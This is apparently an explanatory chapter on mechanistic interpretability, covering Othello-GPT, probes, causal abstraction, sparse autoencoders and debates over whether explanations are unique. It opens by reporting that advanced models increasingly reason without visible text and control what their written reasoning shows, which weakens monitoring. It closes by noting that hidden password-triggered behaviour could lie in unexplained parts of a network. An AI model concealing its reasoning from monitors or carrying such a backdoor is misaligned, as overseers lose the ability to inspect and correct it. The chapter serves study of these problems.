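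Models may also be putting less of their planning into readable text. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and that, when asked, they control what their written reasoning shows better than earlier models did. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.

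These results show that models can now solve harder problems without writing out the steps, but not what has replaced those steps. A model that used to write ten steps and now answers at once may carry out similar steps in its internal states, as the Sokoban agent does with its routes. Or it may have learned to react directly to such problems, like the robot following painted numbers. The model would give the same answers either way, so distinguishing the two possibilities would require an intervention like the one that sent the Sokoban agent down the longer path.

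## Whether the rules researchers find are the ones the network uses

Researchers looking for rules in a network tend to look for ones they can imagine. Hasson and colleagues suspected that researchers often read such rules into the network, and many searches did start from categories the researchers had chosen. Tests can show whether the network uses a rule or researchers have only read it in, but the tests don't all rule out the same mistakes.

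### What each kind of test can rule out

Suppose someone claims that a network detects whether a string has an odd number of ones by tracking whether the count so far is odd. If a probe can read this from the network on new strings, the network contains the information but may not use it. A probe could also fail because the network holds the information in a form that the probe can't read.

An intervention is a stronger test. If researchers flip the state that seems to mean "odd so far" and the answer flips too, the state affects the answer. If the answer stays the same, that is evidence against the claim, unless the network stores a second copy of the state elsewhere. But even when the answer flips, the test doesn't show how the rest of the procedure works.

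The most demanding test, called causal abstraction, compares a whole algorithm with the network. Researchers look for a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's inner states, under which changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching state. They usually test a mapping by swapping states between two runs. For example, the strings 1011 and 1101 both have three ones, so the network answers "odd" to each. After two bits, however, the algorithm's running count of ones is odd for the first string and even for the second. If researchers run the network on 1011 but insert the matching state from 1101, the answer should be "even" under the algorithm, because two more ones follow. The share of swaps that give the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

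Different algorithms can both get a perfect score on the swap test. A program that counts the ones predicts the same answer after every swap as one that tracks only whether the count so far is odd. Although probing is a weaker test than swapping, it can help distinguish them, because the count differs after 00 and 11 but its parity does not. If no probe can tell the network's states after 00 and 11 apart, the network is probably not counting.

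### A board inside a network that saw only moves

Researchers have applied these tests most thoroughly to the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A player therefore has to know the current colour of discs all over the board to tell which moves are legal.

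In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of squares, and the network learned to predict the next one. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then trained another copy without any games that began on C5, one of the four legal opening squares. Its error rate was still 0.02% on sequences that weren't in its training data, so memorised games can't explain the result.

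They next trained probes to predict from the network's inner states whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, misclassified at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer but about 26% on the untrained network, so these probes could not have been computing the board by themselves.

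To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues adjusted its internal states until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 ordinary positions, the new predictions averaged 0.12 errors, while the original predictions, scored against the same altered board, averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 positions that legal play can never reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game could have taught the network how to respond to those positions, so the result is hard to explain if the board exists only in the observer's description.

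The linear probes did poorly because of the categories the researchers had chosen. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and other researchers sorted the discs into "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes were right 62 to 75% of the time at distinguishing black from white, but 99% of the time with the new labels. Getting from "mine" to "black" requires combining the label with whose turn it is. That combination is an exclusive-or, which no linear probe can compute.

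So researchers had started with the wrong categories, black and white, and changed them because of the evidence. If they had merely been projecting, they would have had no reason to do so. The linear probes also let researchers edit the network's representation of the board, and left less room for the probe itself to compute the board state. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the study to seven kinds of language model and found that all of them learned the board layout, with similar features.

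### Many small rules behind the board

A network can use a clear internal representation of the board and still compute it in a complicated way. A person following a game of Othello would update the board after every move. Li's network, which researchers call Othello-GPT, has only eight layers, so it can't work through up to 60 moves one at a time.

Researchers who analyzed the network in 2024 found units that each handle one small situation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one. If a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, the unit marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule doesn't apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board. It can also be wrong, but later layers usually correct the mistake. The 2024 researchers' best guess was that the network computes the state of the board with a large collection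 of such heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

Singh and colleagues automated the search. For each unit, they fitted a decision tree that predicted the unit's activity from up to four tests of the board, such as whether E2 held an opponent's disc. In one layer, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 units. The network continued to choose legal moves when the researchers replaced well-predicted units with their trees, but did much worse when they removed those units.

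They also tested whether the rules were specific, since a move can be legal because of a diagonal line of discs or a row. Singh and colleagues switched off the units whose trees responded to one such line, then looked at positions where only that line made the move legal. With the 16 middle squares left out, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% in control positions, where a different line made the same move legal. The units do what their trees describe, but the probability usually didn't fall that far, so the network must have other ways of recognising the move. Singh and colleagues point out that their trees miss longer rules, and that other researchers have found circuits for flipped discs that don't follow rules of this kind.

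Othello-GPT partly supports each side of the dispute. Its representation of the board is compact and readable, and the network uses it, as those who expect world models would predict. But the procedure that works out the state of the board looks more like Llama3-8B's heuristics for sums. Someone who knows the rules of Othello can predict almost everything the network will do and still know little about how it works out its moves.

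### Several explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. This operation can be built from simpler ones in more than one way. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either.

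The network was small enough for the researchers to examine every part that might do the task alone, and they found 85 circuits that computed exclusive-or perfectly. They could interpret each circuit's units as logical operations in about 536 ways on average, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in all. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under intervention. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

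The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one.

These numbers are large partly because exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, which leaves few cases where two explanations can disagree. Nanda's account of modular addition had to hold for 12,769 problems. Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several logical operations at once. They also found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were as small as the exclusive-or network.

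The circuit test was also lenient because it ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, so a circuit could pass even if the full network relied on other parts. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of a network's states and include a causal reason for leaving any part out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, since one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

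Some researchers think a single explanation isn't necessary. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network make the same predictions about every change anyone might make to it, choosing between them has no practical importance. But their predictions may differ for changes nobody has tested, and Quine's demand for evidence still applies there.

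### Mappings that can match anything

Another weakness of causal abstraction is that its definition doesn't limit how complicated the mapping between network and algorithm can be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without such a limit, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always lead to different inner states and that every layer has some state that would produce each possible answer.

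The proof assumes that each input produces a different inner state. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then identify the input from that state, look up what the algorithm would do, and choose a state that makes the later layers give that answer. The mapping itself computes the algorithm's answer, while the network mainly stores the input.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such mappings can be learned in practice. They gave language models prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one inner variable that recorded whether the two names came in the same order in both sentences. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

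In another experiment, the type of mapping affected which layers seemed to contain the algorithm. A small network had to compute whether two comparisons gave the same result. With linear mappings, researchers could find the comparisons much more easily in the first two layers than in the third, but with nonlinear mappings they could find them almost perfectly in all three.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the sentence task, linear mappings scored close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify the restriction. The mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so they may have learned some of the task themselves.

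Looking only for directions can also hide real structure. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong claim, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak claim, that they represent some features this way. Counterexamples refute the strong claim, such as some language models' arrangement of the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim is hard to refute, because failing to find a direction for one feature doesn't rule out directions for others. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, the layer, the feature and the test data whenever they make such a claim.

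A better reply is to require that a mapping also work on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible mapping failed on sentences containing names it had not seen in training, and they accept that the mapping in their proof amounts to extreme overfitting. Li's Othello results hold up well by this standard. The probes worked on new games, failed on an untrained network, and could be used to edit the network's internal board, even into positions that no game can produce.

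### Readable features from untrained networks

In language models, researchers usually don't know beforehand which features to look for. Because of superposition, they can't simply examine one unit at a time. A popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a helper network that rewrites an inner state $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

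Each direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ is a possible feature, and $z_j$ measures how active it is. Training rewards the helper for rebuilding the state accurately while keeping most of the $z_j$ at zero. A language model then reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. The description gets a high score if it helps a model predict where else the feature will be active.

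*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and to copies with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared.

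A random network can produce readable features because text has structure. The same word enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, so a feature can respond to that word and be described accurately even though the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while those in the random models mostly responded to only one word or a few.

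Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the autoencoders rather than the language model. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four leading autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The designs recovered mainly the most common features.

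The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. One version could turn its directions by up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points, so it could still learn a good deal. Even so, a method that does almost as well with partly random features gives little assurance that its features are the ones the network uses.

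*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) defends the method against the related charge that it finds different features each time. The paper assumes that a model builds its inner states from a fixed set of basic features, and proves that larger autoencoders should then recover more of them, starting with the most common. In two large models that turn text into lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 directions reappeared in all five of the larger sizes tested, up to 131,072. Between 26% and 59% also reappeared in autoencoders trained on different collections of text.

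That much agreement is unlikely to be an accident of the method, but stable features could still come from regularities in the text, which random networks also pass on. Repeating the test on untrained models would show how much of the agreement depends on what a model has learned.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) proposes a way to choose among explanations. Each part of an explanation must be detailed enough to reconstruct what the matching part of the network does, within a chosen margin of error. Researchers should then prefer the shortest explanation that passes this test. The test excludes empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function", and the preference for short explanations discourages mappings that hide a lookup table. People may still disagree about which description is shortest, because that depends on the concepts they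 already have.

### Whether names make a model readable

In 2022, Wentworth argued that building models from named variables instead wouldn't solve the problem. A hand-built model might have a variable called "tree" linked to another called "shade". If someone replaced both names with random strings, the model would make the same calculations, but readers would no longer know what it was about. The names make the model seem readable, but the calculations don't guarantee that the variable called "tree" tracks trees.

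The three-rule list for predicting arrests has this problem on a small scale. A rule about "earlier offences" is easy to follow, but the data column contains only offences the authorities recorded, so a reader who takes the name literally will misunderstand what the rule measures. Wentworth extended the point to large computer programs, where many bugs arise because a variable no longer holds what its name suggests.

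Critics objected that names are only part of what makes a model readable. A person can trace a decision tree from question to answer even if some of the questions have misleading names. Engineers also choose the variables in a hand-built model and decide how data should determine their values, whereas nobody assigns a meaning to a network's units. A hand-built model may also need far fewer parts, and a model that solves a problem with five numbers can reasonably be called more readable than one that needs 5,000.

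Wentworth replied that the comparison should be between systems with the same abilities. People can't write a model of the whole world by hand, so a probabilistic model as capable as a large network would also have to learn most of its structure from data. It might then have billions of unnamed variables. Some critics accepted this but still expected such a model to be easier to study, because its builders would at least know the general method it used to draw conclusions.

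The critics are right about small models, and Wentworth's argument is strongest for large ones. That argument also applies to the labels researchers give to features inside networks. Gurnee and colleagues recognised this when they warned that their French unit might also respond to something else.

### What researchers can aim for

Given these problems, interpretability researchers could aim to understand the training recipe instead of the finished network, as the "glass box" argument recommends. This might have helped with the Othello network. It predicts moves for both players in turn, so someone who thought carefully about the task could have guessed that "mine" and "yours" would be more useful than "black" and "white". But they would have had to look inside the network to confirm the guess, and they could not have found the unit that responds to A4 by studying the recipe.

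Other researchers still want complete mechanisms. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this approach ambitious interpretability and contrasts it with pragmatic interpretability, which seeks methods that help with particular safety tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved towards pragmatic interpretability in 2025. Early that year, the team reported that simple linear probes recognised harmful requests in unfamiliar forms better than sparse autoencoders did, and it made work on autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year, it announced that it would focus on specific problems in AI safety and judge its methods by measurable results, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

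Judging methods by practical tests avoids much of the dispute about uniqueness. A probe that reliably detects harmful requests is useful even if several explanations of the network are equally good. But a method can pass a practical test for the wrong reason and then fail when conditions change. Knowing the mechanism should help people foresee such failures.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, are meant to make inner states readable without a fixed list of features. One model describes an inner state in ordinary words, and another rebuilds the state from the description. If the rebuilt state is accurate, the description must carry much of the information in the original. Wentworth's worry also applies here, because the words could work as a code between the two models without meaning what a reader takes them to mean. A stricter test would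 change one statement in the description, rebuild the state, insert it into the original model and check whether the behaviour changes as the new statement implies.

Such methods still explain only part of what large models do. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that their method for tracing the workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. That figure doesn't necessarily apply to the much more capable models of late 2026. A percentage for a whole model would also depend on which prompts researchers chose and how complete an explanation had to be. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, still describes a gap between what models can do and what people know about how they work.

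How complete an explanation must be depends on what people want to use it for. Engineers correcting one recurring mistake may need to understand only the few parts of the network that cause it. They would need an explanation with almost no gaps to rule out hidden behaviour triggered by a rare password, because that behaviour could be in the unexplained part of the network.
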